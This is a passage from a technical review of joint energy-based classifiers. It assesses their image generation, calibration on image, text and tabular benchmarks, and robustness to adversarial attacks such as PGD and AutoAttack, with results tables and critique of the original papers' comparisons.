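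Yin and colleagues extend the result to the class logits. If the energy is zero, the exponentials of the logits add up to 1, so each logit must equal the logarithm of its class probability. For example, an image with logits 2, 1 and 0 would end up with −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The class probabilities stay the same, but the overall level of the logits, which was supposed to represent how usual an input is, no longer varies among real images. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that DAT's optimum discards this information and rules out any task that depends on relative frequencies.

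The theorem also doesn't guarantee that unfamiliar inputs have higher energy than the data, because a model with zero energy on every possible input, including noise, satisfies all its conditions. Such a model could not generate images by lowering the energy or use the energy to recognize unfamiliar ones. DAT's usefulness must therefore come from training, during which the attack keeps finding regions of low energy away from the data and the weight updates keep raising them. In the two-dimensional experiment with widely spread starting points, the trained D was very close to 1/2 on the data and only slightly lower elsewhere, but its gradients still pointed toward the data.

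Yin and colleagues reply that real training does not meet the theorem's assumptions. PGD stops after a limited number of steps, so images from different starting points end in different places instead of all reaching the lowest energy. They argue that this makes the attack behave like a sampler, and that the quality and variety of the generated images show that it captures variations in density that should vanish according to the theory.

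Good images show that a short attack is a good image generator, as Nijkamp and colleagues found for short Langevin chains, but they don't show that the model assigns the right energies. Some of the images' variety comes from the starting photographs, and the program fixes the class frequencies in advance by generating the same number of images for every class. Yin, Li and Rohde saw images become oversaturated when the attack ran too long, and concluded that their model has no valid steady state. They did not test whether more common images have lower energies.

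Image quality also falls when generation relies on the energy of the image alone.

| Dataset | FID, following one class's logit | FID, following the energy E(x) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 9.1 | 20.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 10.7 | 13.6 |
| ImageNet (ResNet-50, 224 pixels a side) | 6.6 | 18.7 |

### Accuracy, robustness and image quality

The fairest baseline for DAT is the adversarially trained classifier it starts from. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack, with L2 perturbations of up to 0.5 on CIFAR and 3.0 on 256×256 ImageNet. T is the maximum number of attack steps used to generate the contrastive images.

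| Data and network | Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | Adversarial only | 92.43% | 75.73% | 28.41 |
| | DAT, T = 40 | 91.92% | 75.75% | 9.12 |
| | DAT, T = 50 | 90.72% | 74.65% | 7.57 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | Adversarial only | 72.16% | 47.78% | 23.59 |
| | DAT, T = 45 | 65.76% | 45.94% | 10.73 |
| | DAT, T = 50 | 60.12% | 42.55% | 9.53 |
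| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | Adversarial only | 64.91% | 39.96% | 15.12 |
| | DAT, T = 15 | 61.31% | 39.96% | 6.87 |
| | DAT, T = 30 | 55.96% | 37.14% | 5.28 |
| ImageNet, WRN-50-4 | Adversarial only | 71.25% | 45.86% | 37.33 |
| | DAT, T = 30 | 64.45% | 45.84% | 6.23 |
| | DAT, T = 65 | 58.78% | 40.74% | 4.94 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | Adversarial only (L-infinity) | 78.25% | 33.38% | 44.46 |
| | DAT, T = 110 | 75.78% | 56.40% | 3.29 |

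DAT greatly improves the images and, at the smaller values of T, largely preserves robust accuracy. It doesn't raise ordinary accuracy in any of these comparisons, and lowers it by only half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 but by more than six points on CIFAR-100 and with the larger ResNet on ImageNet. Longer attacks improve the images further but reduce accuracy more. With T = 50 on CIFAR-100, DAT is 12 points less accurate than the baseline. Yin and colleagues also favored image quality when choosing which models to publish, picking the checkpoint with the best FID from each run.

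Most of the drop in CIFAR-10 accuracy relative to standard training comes from adversarial training, since DAT's baseline is already about four points below the standard network of Yang and colleagues.

The ConvNeXt-L rows show robust accuracy rising from 33% to 56%, but this is not a fair comparison. The test uses L2 attacks, and the baseline was trained against L-infinity attacks, while DAT's second stage switched to L2. Yin and colleagues also ran the second stage with L-infinity attacks, which allows a fair comparison.

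| ConvNeXt-L | Accuracy | Robust accuracy, L-infinity 4/255 | Robust accuracy, L2 3.0 | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial only, L-infinity | 78.25% | 59.40% | 33.38% | 44.46 |
| DAT, L-infinity | 76.58% | 57.94% | 33.40% | 4.11 |
| DAT, L2 | 75.73% | 51.90% | 56.40% | 3.29 |

With the same kind of attack throughout, DAT lost 1.7 points of accuracy and 1.5 points of robust accuracy. The images from the L-infinity model were also grainy, with scattered bright pixels, although their FID was nearly as good.

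The baseline's FID of 44.46 is also misleading. Yin and colleagues chose the number of generation steps that gave each model its best FID, and for this baseline that number was zero. The score therefore appears to measure the distance between unmodified Open Images photographs and ImageNet.

An ablation on CIFAR-10 separates the effect of the density term from that of milder augmentation. Adding the binary loss while keeping strong augmentation everywhere lowered the FID from 33.0 to 15.4 and raised accuracy slightly, from 92.3% to 92.7%. (The baseline's FID is 33.0 here but 28.4 in the main results.) Accuracy fell, to 91.9%, only when the density term used milder augmentation, which also lowered the FID further, to 9.1. Yin and colleagues suggest that the features adapt to the images used in the density term, while robustness benefits from heavily altered images.

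A classifier that combines robustness with good image quality can also be used to show how a photograph of a cat would have to change to be classified as a dog. The program starts from the original photograph and follows the gradient toward "dog". On CIFAR-10, DAT reached a confidence of about 0.89 in the new class with changes of L2 size 4, and the altered images had an FID of 25.5 relative to real images of that class. RATIO, an adversarially trained classifier that is also trained to give low confidence on unfamiliar images, needed changes of size 8 to reach the same confidence and had an FID of 43.2.

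DAT did not improve every kind of reliability. Its confidence was better calibrated than the baseline's on CIFAR-10 but much worse calibrated on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and its out-of-distribution detection on natural images was at best about equal to the baseline's.

### How large a step ImageNet was

Yin and colleagues call DAT the first energy-based hybrid to reach complex, high-resolution datasets. Langevin-trained models such as the original JEM, JEM++ and SADA-JEM produced their published results on 32×32 images, and a 256×256 ImageNet photograph has 64 times as many pixels.

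Image generators trained with Langevin sampling had worked at resolutions above the 32 pixels of these classifiers, as Du and Mordatch's ImageNet model shows. Yin, Li and Rohde report an FID of 20.4 for a Langevin-trained model of faces at 256 pixels, compared with 17.3 for their own method. However, the Langevin-trained model used a second network to generate its starting images, and faces are a much narrower subject than ImageNet.

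Whether DAT was first also depends on how one categorizes *EGC*, the hybrid trained by denoising. *EGC* also defines an energy, and it had already reached 78.9% accuracy on ImageNet at 256 pixels, with an FID of 6.05. That accuracy is higher than any DAT model's, but DAT generates better images with a smaller network and is far more robust. *EGC*, which had no adversarial training, kept only 13.6% accuracy under the same L2 attack. On CIFAR-10, *EGC* is better than DAT at both classification and generation, with 95.9% accuracy and an FID of 3.3.

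DAT with ConvNeXt-L generates images about as well as VAR-d16, a model that builds images from coarse to fine and has an FID of 3.30. It outperforms two well-known diffusion models, ADM-G (4.59) and LDM-4-G (3.60), but specialized generators in the same comparison do better, with FIDs of 2.27 and 1.73. DAT also has an advantage over all of these models because it transforms existing photographs instead of generating images from noise.

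### Stability, cost and replication

Yin and colleagues trained DAT five times with different random seeds in each of three settings: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet with ResNet-50. They report in an appendix that none of the 15 runs diverged. Accuracy varied little between seeds, with standard deviations of 0.09, 0.75 and 0.16 percentage points, respectively. The repeated runs did not include the ConvNeXt-L model that produced the best results.

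However, these runs were short and began from trained classifiers. The second stage lasted about 10,000 updates (26 epochs) on CIFAR-10 and about 2,000 updates (less than one epoch) on ImageNet with ResNet-50. Knopov's JEMs collapsed only after some 90,000 updates, so an original JEM might also have stayed stable for a run as short as DAT's. Yin, Li and Rohde provide better evidence of lasting stability, having trained with the binary loss for 172,000 to 225,000 updates per dataset. They saw no further stability problems once they had added the gradient penalty. Their networks were not trained on class labels, though, so these results do not fully show how DAT would behave over a long run.

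The short second stage also explains DAT's modest reported overhead. Yin and colleagues count a PGD step as 2 units of compute (one pass forward and one backward to the pixels) and a weight update as 3. With K attack steps for classification, a full update takes 2K + 3 units in the first stage and 2K + 2T + 9 in the second. That is 23 and 109 units for CIFAR-10 (K = 10, T = 40), and 7 and 233 for ConvNeXt-L (K = 2, T = 110), where an update in the second stage takes 33 times as much compute as one in the first. The second stage still adds only 41% to the total compute on CIFAR-10 and 36% with ConvNeXt-L.

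These percentages are relative to adversarial training, which itself takes a lot of compute. By the same count, both stages together take about eleven times as much compute as training a standard CIFAR-10 classifier for 300 epochs, the length of the first stage. With ConvNeXt-L the factor is about three. Someone who already has a robust classifier only needs to run the second stage, which took 20 hours on eight AMD MI300 accelerators for ConvNeXt-L and 2.4 hours on four older MI210s for the smallest ImageNet model.

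All of these results come from the method's developers, and no outside group appears to have published a reproduction. DAT is easier to check than the original JEM, which needed manual restarts, because Yin and colleagues have published their code and anyone can start from existing robust classifiers.

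## Calibration: does the density term make confidence more accurate?

Cross-entropy alone would give perfect calibration with unlimited data, so a density term can help only by correcting errors caused by limited data, usually overconfidence. Researchers have tested joint training on images, text and tabular data, and the results depend heavily on the baseline.

### The original experiment

Grathwohl and colleagues ran their main calibration test on CIFAR-100, using Wide ResNets without batch normalization for both models. The standard classifier reached 74.2% accuracy but was highly overconfident. The JEM reached 72.2%, and they describe it as nearly perfectly calibrated. Yang and Ji list its expected calibration error (ECE) as 4.87%.

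The choice of dataset matters because confidence cannot exceed 1, so overconfidence can add at most the classifier's error rate to the ECE. For the standard network, this limit is 25.8% on CIFAR-100 but only 6.4% on CIFAR-10. Grathwohl and colleagues found that the JEM was better calibrated on CIFAR-10 too, but both networks were well calibrated there because they made so few errors.

The paper's best evidence that the density term itself changes calibration is the CIFAR-10 test with 4,000 labels, described earlier. Adding unlabeled images improved the JEM's calibration, and those images could affect only the density term.

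The CIFAR-100 comparison is weaker than it looks. Grathwohl and colleagues report one result per model, with no spread over random seeds and no proper scoring rule, so it is unclear whether the probabilities improved overall. They also had to restart diverging JEMs with lower learning rates or more regularization. Either change can reduce overconfidence without the density term, and the standard network did not need them. Removing batch normalization from both networks made the architectures equal, but the baseline was then not the classifier most people would have used.

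The JEM also made about 200 more errors than the standard network on the 10,000 test images. Grathwohl and colleagues argue that a less accurate classifier with reliable confidence can be more useful, for example when a system has to decide whether to pass a case to a person. This justifies the lower accuracy only if there is no easier way to get reliable confidence. The paper mentions Platt scaling as an alternative and notes that a JEM needs no additional training data, but it does not test Platt scaling.

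### Temperature scaling

Platt scaling leaves the trained network alone and fits a simple function that turns its raw scores into better probabilities. Temperature scaling is a version for many classes with a single adjustable number, T. It divides all the logits by T before applying the softmax:

p(k | x) = exp(fₖ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T).

The user picks the T that gives the lowest log loss on labeled examples held out from training. (This T has a different purpose from the temperature of a Langevin sampler.)

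Suppose a network gives the logits 4, 2 and 0 to each of 100 held-out images. The first class is correct for 67 of them, the second for 24 and the third for 9.

| | Logits after division | Confidence | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 4, 2, 0 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| T = 2 | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.83 |

Temperature scaling divides the logits by a positive number T, which never changes which logit is largest, so accuracy stays the same. Fitting T takes one run of the network on the held-out examples and almost no computation after that, far less than training a JEM does.

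Temperature scaling needs held-out labels. It also applies the same correction to every input, so a temperature that suits typical inputs may leave predictions on unusual ones overconfident. A density term could in principle avoid this by lowering confidence only on unusual inputs. To show such an advantage, a JEM would have to be better calibrated than a temperature-scaled classifier, not just an uncorrected one.

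### Later results on images

On CIFAR-10, Yang and Ji measured an ECE of 2.35% for JEM++ and 4.2% for the original JEM. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 3.3% and 4.87%. Standard classifiers had a higher ECE than both models on both datasets. JEM++ uses batch normalization, so a JEM can be well calibrated with it. But JEM++ also uses a different optimizer and different starting images, and any of these changes could explain why its ECE is lower than the original JEM's. Yang and Ji did not include temperature scaling either.

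The original JEM's 4.2% on CIFAR-10 is not especially good. With 92.9% accuracy, its ceiling for overconfidence is 7.1%.

Yin and colleagues compared DAT, which uses attacks instead of Langevin sampling, with the adversarially trained classifiers it starts from. The table gives ECE without temperature scaling. For the ImageNet results, T is the maximum number of attack steps used to make the contrastive images.

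| Data and network | Adversarial training only | DAT | DAT with more attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WRN-34-10 | 3.39% | 1.73% | – |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-34-10 | 4.23% | 18.35% | – |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 9.16% | 15.00% (T = 15) | 24.64% (T = 30) |
| ImageNet, WRN-50-4 | 2.66% | 20.20% (T = 30) | 34.74% (T = 65) |

DAT improved calibration on CIFAR-10 but made it much worse on the other datasets. The last figure implies an average confidence of around 90% for a classifier that is right less than 60% of the time. Yin and colleagues suggest that prioritizing image quality may worsen calibration. The two ImageNet networks are consistent with this, since more attack steps gave better images and higher ECE.

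In theory, DAT is perfectly calibrated at its optimum, because each logit there equals the logarithm of the true class probability. Training evidently ends far from that optimum on the harder datasets. Temperature scaling might remove much of the overconfidence, but Yin and colleagues do not report trying it.

Training a network to be less confident can make it underconfident. RATIO, the robust classifier that also learns to give low confidence on unfamiliar images, had this problem on CIFAR-10. Its ECE was 19.35%, although its error rate was below 8%. Overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the error rate, so most of the 19.35% must come from underconfidence.

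### Text

Langevin sampling does not work directly on text, because a sentence cannot be changed in small steps along a gradient. In *Joint Energy-based Model Training for Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models* (2021), He, McCann and colleagues therefore used noise contrastive estimation, which trains the energy function to tell real texts from artificial ones. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on tasks from the GLUE benchmark, such as judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) or deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI and RTE).

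The artificial texts came from GPT-2, another language model. At first they were too easy to recognize, so the energy function learned little. He and colleagues then masked 40% of each training text and had GPT-2 fill the gaps, which produced more convincing imitations. With K artificial texts for every real one, the model's probability that a text x is real is

1 / (1 + K exp(E(x))).

They mostly used K = 8. A text with energy 0 then has a 1/9 probability of being real, the same as guessing, and a text with energy −4 has a probability of 0.87. At the optimum, exp(−E(x)) is the density of x among real texts divided by its density among GPT-2's texts, so a lower energy means that a text is more typical of the real data relative to GPT-2's.

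They compared three energy functions:

- "Scalar": a separate output layer computes the energy, which shares the text encoder with the classifier but not the logits.
- "Hidden": the energy is minus the LogSumExp of the logits, as in a JEM.
- "Sharp-hidden": the energy is minus the largest logit.

The table shows ECE with 20 bins. Temperature scaling and scaling-binning, a related method that also averages probabilities within bins, used half of each task's development set for fitting, and the other half served as the test set.

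| Task | Cross-entropy only | Scalar | Hidden | Sharp-hidden | Temperature scaling | Scaling-binning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.050 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.038 | 0.037 | 0.019 |
| MNLI | 0.067 | 0.038 | 0.032 | 0.027 | 0.024 | 0.030 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 0.068 | 0.047 | 0.044 | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.032 |
| QNLI | 0.043 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.021 |
| QQP | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.026 | 0.021 |
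| MRPC | 0.133 | 0.098 | 0.099 | 0.089 | 0.126 | 0.062 |
| CoLA | 0.182 | 0.150 | 0.131 | 0.133 | 0.109 | 0.048 |
| RTE | 0.279 | 0.207 | 0.148 | 0.182 | 0.235 | 0.042 |
| WNLI | 0.058 | 0.033 | 0.036 | 0.073 | 0.046 | 0.189 |
| Average | 0.102 | 0.073 | 0.063 | 0.069 | 0.072 | 0.052 |

Joint training clearly improved calibration over plain fine-tuning, with little or no loss of accuracy. Extra computation does not explain the gain, since fine-tuning the baseline for more steps made its calibration worse.

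Joint training had no clear advantage over methods that use held-out labels. Its average was close to that of temperature scaling and worse than that of scaling-binning. Temperature scaling did surprisingly little on MRPC and RTE. Scaling-binning reached 0.042 on RTE with the same held-out examples, so they must have contained enough information to correct most of the overconfidence, and a better fit of T might have helped more. The WNLI figures are unreliable because the test half has only about 35 examples.

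He and colleagues regard the comparison without held-out labels as the fair one, because joint training does not use any. When they fitted the two scaling methods to the training set instead, both had an average ECE of 0.096, hardly better than no correction. Scaling has little to correct there, because a network that classifies nearly all its training texts correctly does not look overconfident on them. Joint training is therefore most attractive when every labeled example is needed for training.

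Xu and Zhang (2023), in *Triple-Hybrid Energy-based Model Makes Better Calibrated Natural Language Understanding Models*, dropped the artificial texts. Like HDGE on images, their method compares training examples with each other. Their version of a JEM adds this density term to cross-entropy:

log [ S(x) / Σᵢ S(xᵢ) ],

where S(x) is the sum of the exponentials of the logits for x, after division by 0.1, and the xᵢ are up to 65,536 stored training texts. Their main model, THEM, adds a third term for the density of texts within each class.

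On GLUE, the JEM version had an average ECE of 0.047 and THEM 0.049, better than all three energy functions of He and colleagues and slightly better than scaling-binning. However, the baseline values are the same as in the earlier paper, while Xu and Zhang searched over learning rates and training lengths for their own models and selected the results by accuracy and loss on the development set. Log loss penalizes overconfidence, so this selection may account for part of the improvement.

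They also tested BERT, another pretrained language model, on six topic-classification datasets, averaging five runs with 15 bins.

| Method | Average ECE |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 9.2% |
| Temperature scaling | 5.0% |
| Label smoothing | 4.7% |
| Manifold regularization | 3.5% |
| JEM, contrastive | 2.6% |
| THEM | 2.7% |

Label smoothing trains the network on slightly softened labels, and manifold regularization is designed specifically to reduce overconfidence. All these methods had accuracy within about 0.2 percentage points of 79.8%. Joint training calibrated the classifier much better than temperature scaling did, without reducing accuracy, which makes this the strongest result in favor of joint training on text.

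However, Xu and Zhang's density term does not reward learning a density. Averaged over the training texts, the term is highest when S(x), and therefore the energy, is the same for all of them, whether common or rare. The improvement in calibration therefore probably did not come from learning which texts are unusual.

### Tables of data

d'Hondt and colleagues provide the best-controlled comparison, on the 5 large and 24 small tables described earlier. The cross-entropy network and both JEMs had the same two hidden layers of 512 units and the same number of updates. The table below adds Brier scores, the joint energy model without cross-entropy, XGBoost, and TabFM, a transformer pretrained to classify new tables without further training. The Brier scores here add up the squared errors over the classes.

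| Model | Large: ECE | Large: Brier | Small: ECE | Small: Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 0.019 | 0.215 | 0.146 | 0.308 |
| JEM, Langevin sampling | 0.042 | 0.254 | 0.077 | 0.245 |
| JEM, energy discrepancy | 0.015 | 0.213 | 0.121 | 0.277 |
| Joint energy, no cross-entropy | 0.024 | 0.240 | 0.068 | 0.257 |
| XGBoost | 0.010 | 0.213 | 0.056 | 0.225 |
| TabFM | 0.014 | 0.192 | 0.042 | 0.164 |

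As in the pattern described earlier, Langevin sampling improved Brier scores on small tables and worsened them on large ones, while energy discrepancy improved them slightly on both. XGBoost and TabFM, which have no density term, were better calibrated than either JEM on small tables and at least as well calibrated on large ones.

The length of training explains much of the difference between small and large tables. Every network trained for 2,000 updates on batches of 256 rows, or 512,000 rows in total. That is 8 to 65 passes through the training data for the large tables, but at least 400 for the small ones. Without the usual guards against overfitting, the cross-entropy network could memorize the small tables and become extremely confident.

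The learning rates also differed, at 0.001 for the cross-entropy network, 0.0005 for the JEM trained with energy discrepancy and 0.0001 for the JEM trained with Langevin sampling. All three used Adam, whose steps are roughly proportional to the learning rate, so the weights of the Langevin-trained JEM probably changed much less in the same number of updates. Slower training alone could make a network less overconfident on small tables and leave it undertrained on large ones, which is the pattern in the results. The experiment cannot separate this effect from that of the density term.

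The model without cross-entropy allows a cleaner comparison, because it shares its learning rate and almost all other settings with the JEM trained by energy discrepancy. On small tables its ECE was 0.068, compared with 0.121 for the JEM, and its accuracy was only about one point lower. This suggests that cross-entropy was the main source of overconfidence there and that the density term in the JEM only partly offset it.

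The ECEs on small tables are also quite noisy because the test sets have at most 400 rows. If 400 rows fell evenly into ten bins with true accuracies around 85%, each bin's measured accuracy would typically be off by about 0.045, so even a perfectly calibrated classifier would have an ECE of about 0.045. TabFM's ECE of 0.042 may therefore be close to as low as such a test can measure.

D'Hondt and colleagues set aside 16% of each table for validation. They used these rows for early stopping in XGBoost and to fit a temperature for two classifiers built from diffusion models, which reached ECEs of 0.058 and 0.060 on small tables. They did not use the validation rows for the cross-entropy network or the JEMs, although fitting a temperature to correct those models' confidence would have taken little compute.

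A user who also needs to generate realistic records might still prefer one joint model to two separate ones. d'Hondt and colleagues compared the two options at equal computation, using their combined score. On large tables, a separate classifier and generator were at least as good as the best joint model at every compute budget. On small tables, the only joint model that did better than the separate pair was TabICL, a pretrained transformer rather than a JEM, and only at medium budgets. The best JEM scored 0.57 on small tables, while XGBoost paired with a probabilistic circuit, a generator whose probabilities are exact, scored 0.64 with less than a hundredth of the computation.

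### Why joint training can lower confidence

He et al. suggest that a network that has learned the density can be less confident on unusual inputs. On SST-2, their "hidden" and "sharp-hidden" models spread their probabilities more evenly on high-energy sentences. Joint training lowered the confidence for one such sentence from 0.994 to 0.655, but hardly changed it for a low-energy sentence. They did not find this pattern on QNLI, where joint training reduced ECE by a larger proportion, so lower confidence on unusual inputs cannot be the whole explanation for the improvement in calibration.

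Another possibility is that the density term stops the logits from growing. Cross-entropy keeps pushing the logits apart, whereas the density term also controls their overall level. But the level alone does not limit confidence. The logits 0, −7 and −7 have an energy of about 0, as do three logits of −1.1, yet the confidence is 0.998 in the first case and 0.33 in the second. In the "scalar" model of He and colleagues, the energy does not involve the logits at all. That model still achieved about three quarters of the "hidden" model's average reduction in ECE, so most of the benefit seems to come through the shared encoder.

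Joint training might also smooth the network, so that small changes to an input no longer produce large changes in the logits. But smoothness alone is not enough for good calibration, since DAT was far too confident even though its gradients stayed small throughout training on ImageNet. DAT's results also count against the idea that training on generated inputs is what improves calibration, because the DAT models trained on inputs generated with longer attacks were the worst calibrated. Xu and Zhang's models became better calibrated without any generated inputs.

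D'Hondt and colleagues favor ordinary regularization as the explanation, and it fits more of the evidence. In their tables, the density term helped most where the baseline had overfitted most. Regularization would also explain why Xu and Zhang's term works even though it doesn't account for how common a text is. If this explanation is right, a fitted temperature should provide much of the same benefit.

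The CIFAR-10 test with 4,000 labels is the main result that this explanation does not obviously cover. The JEM there already had a density term, and training that term on more images improved calibration further. Unlabeled data may therefore improve a JEM's calibration in a way that a generic penalty on the weights cannot. Testing this would require comparing the JEM with a temperature-scaled classifier trained on the same 4,000 labels, which Grathwohl and colleagues did not do.

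## Adversarial robustness: first claims and later tests

Grathwohl and colleagues reported that joint training made a classifier considerably more robust without reducing its accuracy. Stronger attacks later removed most, but not all, of the robustness they had measured.

### Why a density model might resist attacks

Grathwohl and colleagues argue that an adversarial image can be very close to a photograph in L2 or L-infinity distance and still be one that the data distribution would almost never produce. The classifier has had almost no training on such images, so its mistakes on them are not surprising. A model that also estimates the density could move an unlikely input to a likelier one nearby and classify that instead. They also cite the resemblance, described earlier, between JEM training and adversarial training.

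The density argument supports moving an input before classifying it, but it does not show that the classifier itself becomes harder to fool. It also assumes that altered images have low density under the model. This is doubtful because an attack that only has to cause an error tends to lower the image's energy and so raise its density. Lowering the energy further may not return the image to the right class.

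The more serious gap is that the density term depends on averages. The images within 8/255 of a training image in L-infinity distance form a cube with 3,072 dimensions. If the classifier is wrong throughout a smaller cube inside it, one tenth as wide, that smaller cube has 10^−3072 of the volume. Even if its energy were 1,000 lower than the energy around it, which would multiply its density by about 10^434, it would contain only 10^−2638 of the large cube's probability. Such a region has practically no effect on the likelihood, and a perfect sampler would never land in it, but an attack may still find it by following the gradient. The density term does not control the worst case near each training image, whereas adversarial training searches for that case at every update.

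### The original tests

Grathwohl and colleagues tested every model on the same 300 randomly chosen CIFAR-10 images. Their main attack was PGD with 40 iterations and 20 random restarts, with the perturbation limited in either L2 or L-infinity norm. For each image, they used a binary search to find the smallest limit at which the attack succeeded, then plotted accuracy against the limit.

JEM was much more robust than the standard classifier in both norms, but at many perturbation limits it was less robust than adversarially trained networks. Grathwohl and colleagues note in its favor that they attacked the same JEM in both norms, while an adversarially trained network mainly resists the kind of perturbation it was trained on.

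Grathwohl and colleagues also tested whether gradient masking explained JEM's robustness to PGD. A defense masks its gradients if they vanish or point in useless directions even though adversarial examples exist nearby. In that case, attacks that need no gradients should do better than PGD. The researchers ran two such attacks, the boundary attack and a brute-force search called the pointwise attack. The boundary attack often failed to find a starting point for JEM, so they started it from a correctly classified image of another class. PGD was more effective than both attacks, and they concluded that JEM's gradients were usable.

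A further experiment started from noise and changed it until a network was more than 90% confident that it showed a car. The standard classifier reached that confidence while the image was still shapeless noise, whereas with JEM, recognizable parts of cars appeared first. This fits the idea that joint training gives the class gradients some visual meaning, but the experiment does not measure how well the classifier withstands small changes to photographs.

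### Refining an input before classifying it

The most robust version of JEM used its sampler at test time. It ran one or ten Langevin steps starting from the input, which should move an unlikely image to a likelier one, and classified the result. Langevin steps contain noise, so the same input can give a different answer each time. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore ran the refinement n times and averaged the log probabilities:

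(1/n) Σᵢ log p(k | xᵢ),

where xᵢ is the result of the i-th run. They used n = 5, after finding that ten runs gave nearly the same results with one refinement step.

Defenses that use random noise can look stronger than they are, because an attack computed from the gradient for one draw of the noise may not work under another. Attackers therefore average the gradient over many draws, a technique called expectation over transformations. Suppose that raising a pixel's value increases the loss with an average slope of 1, and that the noise makes individual slopes vary with a standard deviation of 5. A single gradient then has the right sign only 58% of the time, compared with 67% for an average of 5 gradients and 81% for an average of 20.

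Grathwohl and colleagues used this technique and let the attacker compute gradients through the refinement steps. Du and Mordatch had not allowed this when they tested their own energy-based model, so Grathwohl and colleagues repeated that test with the stronger attack. Du and Mordatch's model had poor accuracy on unaltered images but was more robust than JEM to L-infinity changes above 12/255.

### AutoAttack on the original JEM

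Croce and Hein included JEM in their first large test of AutoAttack, using the full CIFAR-10 test set and L-infinity limits.

| Refinement steps | Accuracy, no attack | 4/255, as first reported | 4/255, AutoAttack | 8/255, as first reported | 8/255, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.8% | 50.8% | 42.6% | 19.8% | 6.4% |
| 1 | 92.3% | 67.1% | 45.5% | 41.8% | 8.2% |
| 10 | 91.0% | 72.6% | 48.0% | 47.6% | 9.9% |

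With ten refinement steps, accuracy at a perturbation limit of 8/255 fell from 47.6% in the first tests to 9.9% under AutoAttack. The small original sample of 300 images cannot explain the drop, because its margin of error is only about six percentage points either way. The ten steps appeared to add 28 points in the first tests, but under AutoAttack they added less than four, and they reduced accuracy on unaltered images by nearly two points.

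Croce and Hein made adversarial examples for the version without refinement and reused them on the other two, without attacking the refinement itself. Grathwohl and colleagues had tried the same kind of transfer and found that refinement often restored the correct class. The results probably differ because of how the two groups made their examples. A search for the smallest successful change produces images barely across the boundary between two classes, so a slight movement can bring them back. An attack that uses the full allowed change to raise the loss pushes images much further into the wrong class.

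The original PGD attack's weakness against the version without refinement, which involves no randomness, is harder to explain. AutoAttack's most successful component against this version was also a form of PGD with the same cross-entropy loss, and it alone cut accuracy to 7.2%. It ran for 100 iterations and adjusted its step size automatically, so the original attack probably used poor step sizes or too few iterations.

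The gradient-free check could not reveal this problem. Square Attack, the gradient-free component of AutoAttack, left the same network with 73.1% accuracy, and PGD can easily beat such an attack while still missing most of the adversarial examples. The check rules out completely useless gradients, but it does not show that PGD came close to the worst case.

### Robustness in L2 and the cost in accuracy

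JEM does better against small L2 changes. In *Adversarial Robustness on In- and Out-Distribution Improves Explainability*, Augustin, Meinke and Hein (2020) ran AutoAttack with an L2 limit of 0.5 on a published JEM without refinement and on several networks they had trained.

| Training | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 96.2% | 0.0% |
| JEM | 92.8% | 40.5% |
| ACET | 94.1% | 52.3% |
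| Adversarial, limit 0.25 | 94.0% | 65.0% |
| Adversarial, limit 0.5 | 90.8% | 70.4% |
| RATIO, limit 0.25 | 93.5% | 70.5% |

The gap between 0.0% and 40.5% suggests that some of JEM's robustness is real, since AutoAttack is a strong test and JEM's training included no adversarial examples. The networks differ in design, though, so joint training may not account for the whole gap.

Grathwohl and colleagues presented JEM's robustness as coming with almost no loss of accuracy, whereas adversarial training usually lowers accuracy. But a network trained adversarially with half the perturbation limit used in the test was 1.2 points more accurate than JEM and also more robust, with 65.0% accuracy under attack. Anyone who wants moderate robustness with little loss of accuracy can get more of it by weakening adversarial training than by adding a density term.

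Like JEM, ACET trains on inputs generated using gradients but never on adversarial versions of the labeled images. It takes auxiliary photographs from outside the training classes, changes each one within an L2 limit to raise the network's confidence, and trains the network to give all classes equal probability on the changed photographs. ACET was more robust than JEM. Augustin and colleagues reason that the network learns to ignore irrelevant features on the auxiliary photographs, and that this carries over to the training classes. A similar side effect could explain JEM's robustness without appealing to density, although ACET had a large collection of extra photographs and JEM did not.

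Yin and colleagues list the same 40.5% for JEM, alongside 31.93% for SADA-JEM and 75.73% for adversarial training. (Their own DAT matches adversarial training, which it includes.)

### JEM++ and SADA-JEM

The first tests of both successors, JEM++ and SADA-JEM, used PGD. Yang and Ji found their JEM++ about as robust as JEM and less robust than adversarially trained networks. Yang and colleagues found the robustness of their SADA-JEM similar to JEM's.

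Yang and colleagues also found that SADA-JEM became much less robust when training used more sampling steps per update, even though its accuracy on unaltered images rose. This is hard to reconcile with the density argument, because more steps should give a better density model. They adopt an explanation from Zhu, Ma and colleagues. Training raises the energy of generated images, and more steps bring those images closer to real ones, so the energy surface becomes steeper around the data, which helps an attacker. On this account, robustness depends on where the images generated during training lie, not on how well the model fits the data.

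*Your Classifier Can Do More*, a 2026 paper by Jiang, Wang and colleagues, reports L-infinity AutoAttack results for all three models. The table combines them with the L2 results above. The last row gives the baseline of Yin and colleagues for L2 and the best of the nine adversarial training methods that Jiang and colleagues compared for L-infinity.

| Model | L2, 0.5 | L-infinity, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
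| Standard classifier | 0.0% | 0% |
| JEM | 40.5% | 4.28% |
| JEM++ | – | 41.06% |
| SADA-JEM | 31.93% | 29.63% |
| Adversarial training | 75.73% | 55.52% |

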